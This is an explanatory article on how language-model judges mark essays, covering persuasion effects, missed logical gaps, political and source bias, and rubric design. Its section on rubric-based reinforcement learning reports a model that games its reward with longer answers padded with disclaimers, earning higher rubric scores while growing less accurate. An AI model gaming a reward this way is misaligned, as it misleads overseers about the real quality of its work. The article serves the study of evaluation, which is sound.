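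An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion did, and techniques that relied more on rhetoric worked no better than the others. Explanations with no specific support for the answer had a slight effect in the opposite direction, so the judges were responding to apparent reasons and not merely to extra text.

An examiner's pass mark illustrates the difference between a threshold and the ability to discriminate. If an examiner lowers the pass mark from 60 to 50, more weak essays pass and so do more good ones, but the examiner still ranks the essays as well as before. If the examiner can no longer tell weak essays from good ones, their marks overlap and no pass mark will separate them. Signal detection theory measures the two separately:

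$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\right]$$

Here $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, $R_c$ is the share of correct answers it rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a looser threshold. With the average rates in the table, adding a plain justification moves *c* from −0.46 to −0.84, while *d′* hardly changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and also found that the threshold became looser on average, with no clear change in discrimination.

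The judges accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer correct ones. These changes mostly offset each other, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

The same formula explains the maths results. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 12 percentage points more of the wrong steps than GPT-4.1, but both have a *d′* of about 2.15. DeepSeek caught more only because it rejected all steps more readily, right or wrong. The *d′* for o4-mini is 2.66, so it was better than either at telling right steps from wrong ones.

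A user can instruct a lenient judge to be stricter, but this does not reliably make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a test with ten of the judges, telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms when they also saw persuasive explanations. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of 1 point for another.

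Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not follow the general pattern and rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. However, Luna became more accepting with explanations on a separate set of images.

These judges could have checked each answer against an image. A judge of an essay has to assess the reasons themselves, so good reasons should make it more favourable. The finding is most relevant to essays that support their thesis with coherent but inadequate reasons, because the judge may treat the presence of support as enough.

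### Flaws that nobody asked about

In ordinary marking, judges are rarely asked about one particular step. The closest experiment to essay marking is in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025), which used a language model to break the link between evidence and claims in 133 published AI papers. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause, which is close to the gap in the revolt paragraph. Others added a result that the experiments didn't support, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion. For comparison, a second set of copies had harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

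Twelve automatic reviewers, built on models up to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then wrote general reviews of the papers. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many comments concerned the research logic, how positive each review was, and its score. The effect of the flaws did not differ significantly from that of the harmless edits on any of the three measures.

A non-significant result can mean that the test is too weak, so the study also included an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score. The test easily detected this reviewer's response. Averaged over the three measures, the effects of the flawed and harmless edits differed by 1.70 standard deviations for the artificial reviewer and by at most 0.13 for the real ones. A few real reviews may still have mentioned the flaws, but on average the flaws didn't change the reviews much.

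Some of the planted flaws may not have been real. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits they checked made the paper less sound, but their agreement on this question was low. The study didn't test human reviewers on the same papers, and people could easily miss one altered claim in a long paper too. The models also weren't asked directly about the altered claims, so it's unclear whether they couldn't detect the flaws or just didn't look for them.

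*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026) compares models with human reviewers, though without planted flaws. The benchmark had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to two AI conferences, and sorted each criticism by topic. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than the human reviewers did, and for seven models the gap was between 14 and 20 percentage points. Clarity included the logical flow of the argument, which received a share 3.6 to 5.5 points lower from most models than from humans. Several models instead criticised reproducibility more often, for instance because a paper came without code.

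The difference remained even though the models' prompt included logical flow in its long list of criteria. But a smaller share of criticisms doesn't prove that the models missed flaws. They had to choose three to five main weaknesses, so each comment about missing code left less room for others. A comment about an unsupported conclusion could also fall under "validity of conclusions", which counted as technical quality.

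A judge can also mark harshly without paying close attention to the argument. GPT-5.4 rated papers from the two ICLR conferences about half a point lower than people did on a ten-point scale, but across the whole benchmark, the share of its criticisms that concerned clarity was 15 percentage points lower than people's.

Legal writing is closer to the humanities. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models attempted the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. According to the human assessment, none of their judgments was logically sound and the reasoning was often disjointed. GPT-4o marked the same judgments, rated their flow of logic very highly and largely overlooked these weaknesses. Flow of logic was one of its marking criteria, so a general request to mark the logic didn't help. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

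An incomplete record can also lead a judge to miss faults it would otherwise catch. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if documents were up to date. From the texts alone, Gemini caught 23 of 24 faults. When it also received an official-looking record that omitted the relevant links, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. A marking guide that doesn't mention a flaw might have a similar effect on an essay judge, but the experiment did not test this.

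### Flaws that do not lower the mark

A judge's scores may not fully reflect the flaws it finds. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor checked research packages designed for AI agents to read. It flagged one type of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower its score on the relevant criterion as far as the rubric required. In 17 of 23 packages, it also rounded the overall average up to the acceptance threshold.

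*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the same problem in marking students' maths. In two of its worked cases, the judge named the student's key error but still gave a higher mark than the expert. The experts required the rubric's milestones, while the judge gave credit for a plausible approach or a correct final answer. These selected examples don't show how common the problem is, but they show that a judge can comment correctly and still give the wrong mark. A study that counts only comments or only marks would miss this.

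### From mathematics to essays

A maths judge can usually check a step using the problem and the earlier steps. Likewise, a judge can tell from the revolt paragraph alone that spreading before a revolt is not the same as being necessary for it. But it needs outside knowledge to decide whether an unstated premise that historians would accept closes the gap, and to detect that the writer has left out six rebel towns without a press.

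*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) coded 49 categories of defect by how much of the evidence for them lay outside the text, then compared a judge's performance with and without extra context. The context lowered performance by an average of 0.10 when all the evidence was in the text, and raised it by 0.21 when all of it was outside. The pattern was weaker when two sets of translations were excluded, and the categories did not come from humanities essays. The results still suggest that a judge given only the essay will struggle most with omissions.

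The detection rates of 83 to 95% for wrong maths steps are therefore a poor guide to how often judges will notice missing premises in essays. Newer models may reason better than the ones in those experiments, but better reasoning doesn't replace evidence missing from the essay. Asking judges directly about gaps also risks false alarms. The maths judges reported errors in 40 to 55% of flawless solutions, and an essay has many more steps that someone could reasonably question.

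Essays also have no agreed answer against which to count a judge's mistakes. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three models marked the same answers to Thai bar exam questions. One answer reached the right result without citing the provision that decided the case. One examiner called this a failure of reasoning and gave the answer 1 mark. Another thought the provision was implicit and gave it 7, and the third gave it 8. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the missing citation but called the reasoning sound and gave the answer 5.5. Claude also gave it 5.5, and Gemini gave it 6. The models' marks were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but that average falls between two conflicting readings of the answer and represents neither.

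## How do judges treat slanted writing?

The fluent paragraph about the revolt leaves out six rebel towns that had no press, which weakens its argument and also slants it. Using a model to mark such a paragraph raises three questions: whether the model can recognise slant when asked, whether slant changes its mark for something else, such as reasoning, and whether it gives higher marks to positions it tends to take itself. Each question needs its own test, because a judge could label every loaded word correctly and still favour one side of a debate.

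### Recognising slant

*Seeing Like an AI* tested whether three models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Half of the passages were ones that Wikipedia editors had changed because of bias, and half were the editors' neutral rewrites. The models labelled them correctly 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 averaged 61%, Mistral Medium 59% and ChatGPT 3.5 55%. Some prompts left neutrality undefined, while others included Wikipedia's policy or ten labelled examples, but the prompt made no significant difference to any model's accuracy.

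When the prompts contained no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased. Its average accuracy with those prompts was 54%, so it must have flagged about 87% of the biased passages and 79% of the neutral ones, which made its warnings almost worthless. Mistral Medium made the opposite mistake and called too many passages neutral, while GPT-4's errors were balanced. The models' explanations suggested that they relied on simple cues such as highly subjective adjectives. A judge that works this way would probably notice "fantastic" but miss the omission of the rebel towns.

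Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Wikipedia's editors also argue about neutrality. Over three years, they rewrote the 39 facts in the article on clean coal technology 142 times. The three models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

More recent studies test whether judges can place a text on the political spectrum. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges and three people rated 100 texts from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.626. The researchers chose texts from the condition in which the model judges agreed least, so the correlation may understate how well the judges usually match human ratings.

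Judges' scores can correlate well with the slant of texts even when their midpoint is shifted. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced text, using a scale where positive scores mean left. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, respectively. The judges agreed closely, so comparing their scores would not have exposed the shift. However, there was only one balanced text, and it may itself have leaned slightly left.

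### Emotional tone

Loaded wording often has an emotional tone, which is the part of slant that researchers have tested most directly. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers to 150 maths and science questions. A language model had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | No added tone | Tone added to the better answer | Tone added to the worse answer |
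|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |

Emotional wording lowered an answer's chances with every judge, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not penalize it on the worse answer. The newer judges hardly ever switched to the worse answer when it had the emotional tone, as they would have if they rewarded emotion. A cheerful tone did the least harm. The typical 2026 language model kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer became cheerful, but only 20 to 25% when it became sad, angry or fearful.

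Part of the penalty may be fair. One angry answer to a question about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a reader who wanted help could reasonably prefer the other answer. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer and more coherent, so a rewrite that made it less clear could have removed its advantage. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which also suggests that the rewrites differed in more than tone. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgements of the same answers could settle this.

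Some evidence suggests that judges also penalize departures from formal prose in essays, although emotional language is less out of place in an essay about slavery than in an arithmetic problem about car prices. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models gave essays lower scores for informal language and non-native phrasing. The experiment varied register but not slant.

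A penalty for emotion wouldn't lower the score of an essay that is calm but one-sided. None of these experiments kept the tone constant and varied only how much of the opposing evidence a text included, so they don't show whether one-sidedness raises or lowers a score.

LLM judges may not reliably notice weak support for a political claim. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments for and against a policy. The original human study had classed each argument as strong or weak. Only o3-mini and a Mistral model rated the arguments about drilling roughly as expected, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law. The models tested are older than the best current judges.

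A better test of slant would separate emotion from the quality of the evidence. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) does this in simulated debates by varying a speaker's competence and rhetoric independently. An expert can make an emotional case citing relevant research, and a novice can present a simple causal argument as common sense. If essays were varied in the same way, researchers could tell whether a judge was penalizing emotion or the weak evidence that sometimes comes with it.

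### Positions that the judge tends to take

Whether language models appear left-leaning, as researchers often describe them, depends on how their politics are measured. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, however, they looked centrist and were inconsistent across languages. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Models therefore have no single political lean that a teacher could measure once and subtract from a judge's marks.

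Which slant scores higher also depends on the topic. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Nearly all gave higher scores to left-leaning statements overall, including on climate, energy and labour unions, but scored right-leaning statements higher on tax. Reward models trained to score truthful statements higher showed the same pattern.

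These were short statements of opinion, so the judges may have scored the positions themselves because they had little else to assess. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), judges gave very low scores to one-word answers, such as "Agree", on questions without a consensus. Taking a side is evidently not enough to earn a good score, but a judge might score one side higher when both give reasons.

For essays, the direct test would be to write equally good arguments for opposite positions and compare their marks. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports randomised trials in a setting close to the one needed. AI grades for students' short answers differed very little on average from instructors' grades, but the researchers say they did not design the study to examine ideological skew. An average could easily hide such skew, because if a judge added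 3 marks to every answer on one side and subtracted 3 from every answer on the other, the average difference would be zero in an evenly divided class.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) found a judge that was fairly steady on a political subject. A Claude model compared pairs of answers about international conflicts and scored them for bias. Hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on its scores, and using a judge from another developer led to the same main conclusions. But the model was asked to look for unequal treatment of countries, which may have made it more careful than it would be when marking an essay for quality.

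### The named source of an argument

A judge's ratings can also depend on who supposedly wrote a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten attributions, producing 192,000 ratings. When no source was named, average agreement was above 90%.

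Attributing statements on international relations to "a person from China" lowered agreement by 24.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. Across all topics, DeepSeek's drop was only 6.2 points. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China.

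DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person, so a general dislike of Chinese authors doesn't explain all the results. The ratings also measured agreement, whereas an essay marker should be able to give an essay a high mark while disagreeing with its thesis.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered study in which models rated the strength of arguments. The study tested whether the effect of a source depends on what the text says. Suppose a rating is the sum of the text's quality *q*, a fixed preference for its source *p*, and an extra effect *f* of that particular combination:

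$$\text{rating}_{t,s} = q_t + p_s + f_{t,s}$$

If *f* is zero, the gap between two sources is the same for every text. In GPT-6 Sol's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap varied widely from text to text.

| Argument | CODEPINK, an anti-war group | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

Subtracting one gap from the other removes both *q* and *p*, leaving an interaction of −0.301. The same national-security argument received a much lower rating under an anti-war group's name than under a conservative group's name, while the name hardly affected the rating of the civil-rights argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also had interactions larger than 0.05 on German and Swiss topics. GPT-4o and Jev, a typed decision model, had interactions smaller than 0.05 on every pair.

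The study had no version without a source, so it can't show whether the anti-war group's name lowered the rating or the Republicans' name raised it. Loi also stresses that the study did not vary a source's expected position separately from its familiarity or expertise.

A surprising source can lower or raise an argument's rating. In an earlier, exploratory audit, Loi gave Claude Sonnet 4 an argument for keeping Germany's limit on government borrowing. The model rated it 0.65 without a source and 0.60 when it was attributed to a Social Democrat, and wrote that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, the rating of an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. The model cited his apparent change of mind as evidence that the case for reform was strong. The model gave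 these ratings one after another in the same conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

Labels with no obvious connection to the argument have much less effect. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, notes saying that an answer's author was, for example, a woman or a refugee changed at most 2 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 language models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained fallacies. Labelling the comments as written by a person, an AI or both made no significant difference between any two conditions, although the same labels swayed human readers. The topics were deliberately neutral, so no author seemed out of place. Together with Loi's results, these findings suggest that a source matters most when it clashes with the content, but no single experiment has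 compared labels that clash with labels that don't on the same texts.

Loi argues that considering the source of a claim isn't always a bias. When a reader can't check a claim, it matters who is making it, and a conservative institute that supports a carbon tax may give stronger evidence than an environmental group would. The problem arises when doubts about whether a source really holds a view lower the mark for the argument. An essay can contain both claims that readers must take on trust and reasoning they can assess directly. A historian should ask who wrote a memoir before trusting it, but the memoir writer's politics don't affect the quality of the historian's inference from it.

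### Ambiguous words in a rubric

A rubric that awards marks for "objectivity" requires an LLM judge to apply a word with several legitimate meanings. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that people often settle on a meaning for such words by debating and justifying it, whereas a model may simply choose one and return a verdict. The user then receives a result that looks neutral but depends on a value judgement that nobody discussed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse.

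In Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park*, a wealthy English family owns an estate in Antigua. A hypothetical postcolonial essay argues that the novel makes the family's comfort depend on enslaved people and then keeps those people out of sight. The essay states its critical approach at the start and calls the estate's income "plunder". It discusses the scene that fits its thesis least well, in which the heroine recalls asking about the slave trade, but not rival interpretations of the novel.

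| Meaning of "objectivity" | Likely mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | Low | "Plunder" is a moral judgement |
| Balance between interpretations | Low | The essay develops only one |
| Fair use of evidence | High | It deals with an awkward scene |
| Openness about standpoint | High | It names its approach |

Each meaning is defensible, but a neutral tone is a poor standard for this kind of criticism, because the choice of the word "plunder" is part of the essay's argument. The same would be true of "patriarchal" in a feminist essay on the novel. If the judge gives 4 out of 10 for objectivity, the student can't tell whether to find more evidence or cut the moral vocabulary, and cutting it might remove part of the thesis.

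Human markers also choose between meanings, often without saying so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. One model can apply the same choice to a vast number of cases, users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and it usually lacks an institution's procedures for challenging a decision. The first reason is the strongest for essay marking, because a popular model could affect thousands of classes rather than the one an eccentric teacher affects. A university could provide a way to challenge marks by letting students appeal to a human marker.

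They also accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. Because a mark is a single number, the model has to choose a meaning when it grades, but it could at least state which one it used.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often ambiguity collapse happens. One of its examples is a tutoring chatbot that gave only one meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. But the chatbot called the light a symbol of "my yearning for the past", apparently speaking as Gatsby, so a single point of view is unsurprising.

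Better evidence comes from a Thai bar-exam study described in *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers. The marking rules didn't settle a question, and three examiners disagreed on it. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave marks at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Asking a second or third model would not have helped a student whose work relied on the minority reading.

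Judges sometimes reveal the choice in their explanations. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* describes another Thai exam answer, to which the three examiners gave 0, 4 and 3 marks. Claude gave it 4 and explained that it was reading the candidate's conclusion as close enough to the official answer. Two of the examiners disagreed with that reading, but Claude didn't mention that another reading was possible.

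Defining "objectivity" in the rubric may not be enough, since Wikipedia's detailed policy barely helped the older models to identify biased passages. None of the studies described here tests long essays that differ only in slant or position, which is the evidence humanities teachers most need. Researchers could prepare two versions of the *Mansfield Park* essay with the same claims and evidence, one keeping its moral vocabulary and the other using more detached language, and have literary scholars confirm that the argument was equally good in both. Judges could then mark each version twice, first with "objectivity" undefined and then with it defined as fair use of evidence. If the version with moral vocabulary lost marks only when the word was undefined, the judges had probably taken objectivity to mean a neutral tone. If it lost marks both times, a definition would not be enough to prevent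 the penalty.

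## Why can an essay with logical gaps score well on a rubric?

Suppose two students each expand one of the paragraphs about the revolt into a full essay. One keeps the fluent paragraph's argument, including the leap from the spread of print to the claim that "without print there would have been no revolt". The other keeps the plain paragraph's modest conclusion, which follows from its evidence.

A judge marks both essays against ten equally weighted criteria. Eight are presence-based, meaning an essay meets them by containing something, such as a thesis or a source. The ninth requires the conclusion to follow from the evidence. The tenth is absence-based, meaning an essay meets it by avoiding a fault, in this case unsupported claims.

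| Criterion | Essay with the gap | Sound essay |
|---|---|---|
| States a thesis | Met | Met |
| Gives historical background | Met | Met |
| Gives figures | Met | Met |
| Uses a primary source | Met | Met |
| Has an introduction and a conclusion | Met | Met |
| Discusses another historian's view | Met | Not met |
| Compares the revolt with another one | Met | Not met |
| Explains the revolt's wider importance | Met | Not met |
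| The conclusion follows from the evidence | Not met | Met |
| Contains no unsupported claims | Not met | Met |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The essay with the gap wins even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly. When a rubric simply adds up points, a comparison with another revolt counts as much as the inference on which the whole essay depends, so coverage can make up for bad reasoning. The sound essay should lose marks for its omissions, and a teacher who mainly wants breadth might accept this ranking, but one who set the essay to test historical argument would not.

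Errors by the judge can raise the score further. Judges often overlook missing steps, so suppose this one misses each of the two faults half the time. Each failed criterion then earns half its points on average, and the expected score of the essay with the gap rises to 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90. If the two misses are independent, the essay gets a perfect score one time in four.

Giving more weight to reasoning can reverse the order. Let *w* be the share of the marks that the last two criteria carry together, and *m* the chance that the judge misses each fault. The sound essay has the higher expected score when

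$$w > \frac{3}{11 - 8m}$$

The two criteria need more than 27% of the marks if the judge is perfect, and more than 43% if it misses half the faults. In the table they carry 20%. The formula also assumes that the judge never finds nonexistent faults in the sound essay, which would raise the threshold.

Changing a rubric's weights can't separate two essays that score the same on every criterion. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and varied only how the verdicts were combined. Neither different weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the results, which suggests that the choice of criteria matters more than the method of combining verdicts.

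### Criteria that judges credit wrongly

Developers who train models on rubric scores face a version of this problem called reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied it by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric for that question, and the reward was

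$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, which is positive for a desirable feature and negative for a fault, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. An answer therefore earns points for having desirable features and for avoiding faults. In the revolt example, the scores remain 0.80 and 0.70 even if the tenth criterion becomes a negative one, "contains unsupported claims". All the weights in the training data were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

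A high reward can mislead because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. To measure the first problem, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubric the same and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

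With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Some of the stronger judge's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. In a separate test against human experts' verdicts, it did about as well as the individual panel members.

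Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The examples in the table are invented to show what each mistake would look like in an essay on the revolt.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a requirement with several parts | 32.9% | The criterion requires a rival explanation and a reply to it, but the essay only mentions the rival |
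| Accepts too few items | about 3% | The criterion requires three sources, but the essay has two |
| Infers something the writer never stated | 17.9% | The judge supplies the reason why the rebels needed print |
| Accepts a claim without the required support | 16.6% | The essay says that pamphlets changed people's minds but doesn't explain how |
| Accepts a related but different idea | about 8% | The criterion requires evidence of reading, but the essay has evidence of printing |
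| Accepts anything on the right topic | 21.1% | The criterion requires a specific point about the rebels' letters, but the essay discusses them only in general |

The first mistake was the most common, even though the judge had instructions to reject any criterion that was not fully met. Inferring something unstated and accepting an unsupported claim are the mistakes most similar to overlooking a logical gap.

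Both judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. A better judge may make the same kinds of mistake less often. Models sorted the mistakes by type, so the percentages are approximate. The sample contains only cases of undeserved credit, so it can't show how often judges are too strict.

### What the rubrics left out

To study the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the original model. The panel judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

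The panel's ratings without the rubric show what changed. The scale runs from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had made the answers more complete and worse in every other respect. Their average length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

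The rubrics rewarded the model for writing this way. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Almost half of the total weight was for making specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, including 3.6% for criteria that required the judge to verify that the content was correct. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

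This imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't list every way an answer might mislead. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) used rubrics for research questions that have a similar pattern, with negative weights on only 415 of 3,934 criteria (about 11%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one measures weight and the other counts criteria. A criterion with a positive weight can also require the absence of a fault.

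The evidence that presence-based criteria caused the decline is correlational. As the trained model's answers met more of these criteria, they also became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to meeting these criteria, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from the extra claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the cause directly by training a second model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria, and they trained only once in each set-up.

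HealthBench offers a partial comparison because absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in its physician-written rubrics. Without a rubric, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original model's on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 points on the main medical questions. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model when using the rubric but the original model without it on 33% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70% of the main prompts. These results would be expected if absence-based criteria keep a rubric closer to overall quality, but HealthBench also has different questions and rubric writers.

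The judges also had guidance when they worked without a rubric. Their instructions defined conciseness as a quality, told them to pay special attention to factual errors, and specified that a long list with several mistakes should score lower than a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style, and different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. No human readers compared the two models' answers, so doctors or patients may not share the panel's preference.

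All of this evidence comes from medicine and science, and students don't go through thousands of rounds of training. But they often see the rubric before they write, which can also raise scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the original model the criteria along with each medical question, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. Many of those criteria contained the required facts, so the model was partly copying the answers. A history rubric reveals less, but a student who reads "discusses another historian's view" can meet that criterion with a paragraph that adds nothing to the argument.

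### Better judges and the same rubric

A more capable judge would miss fewer faults, but it would deduct the same number of points for each one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports that cheap and expensive models can give almost identical marks when they have the same detailed guidance. Six inexpensive judge set-ups marked AI-written answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. Six set-ups of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks.

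Most of this consistency came from the official answers. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, and the judges' reliability hardly changed. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. The marks also rose by an average of 7.4% of the total available.

A history essay has no official answer, so judges may mark it more like Lin's six questions without a published rubric, which were mostly free-form writing. The judges gave every answer to those questions much the same mark, with a standard deviation between answers of 0.043 of full marks, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the other questions. The questions themselves may explain part of this difference. The experiment had no human markers, so it shows how consistently the judges applied the rubrics, but not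 whether the marks were right.

In Lin's results, longer answers to the same question tended to get higher marks, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, but a comparison across the writers showed no preference for length as such. The higher marks may reflect coverage, since a long answer can meet more criteria. When most of a rubric's criteria are presence-based, an extra paragraph on a new topic earns a point even if it has no bearing on the thesis, though padding that adds no content may earn nothing.

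### Points for spelling and register

Additive rubrics can have the same effect when people do the marking. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed marks that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays, and four older models, including GPT-4o, wrote the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the school students' essays averaged 53.44.

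The table shows some of the criteria behind that lead. The differences come from unrounded averages.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Relevance, sufficiency and depth of evidence | 15 | 6.94 | 12.16 | +5.23 |
| Counterargument | 5 | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
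| Logical links between sentences | 5 | 3.33 | 4.50 | +1.17 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |

Spelling and register account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the lead. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 marks for register were also the maximum. The two criteria were worth 15 points in total, as much as the three evidence criteria combined. A language model almost never misspells a word, so it starts with an advantage unrelated to the quality of its argument.

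But these essays differ from the revolt example. The models also did better on evidence, counterargument and the links between sentences, and they would still lead by about 10 points out of 85 if spelling and register didn't count. The study shows that readers can't always tell from the total where the points came from. It doesn't show that weak arguments beat strong ones, because it didn't identify logical gaps in any of the essays.

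The sample is also very small, with two student essays from each of three school levels. The models' lead shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high-school level, but with so few essays that pattern could easily be due to chance. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they recorded a guess about each essay's source as they marked it. Their suspicions could have influenced their marks in either direction. They also disagreed widely about creativity and natural phrasing, so the students' lead on those criteria is uncertain.

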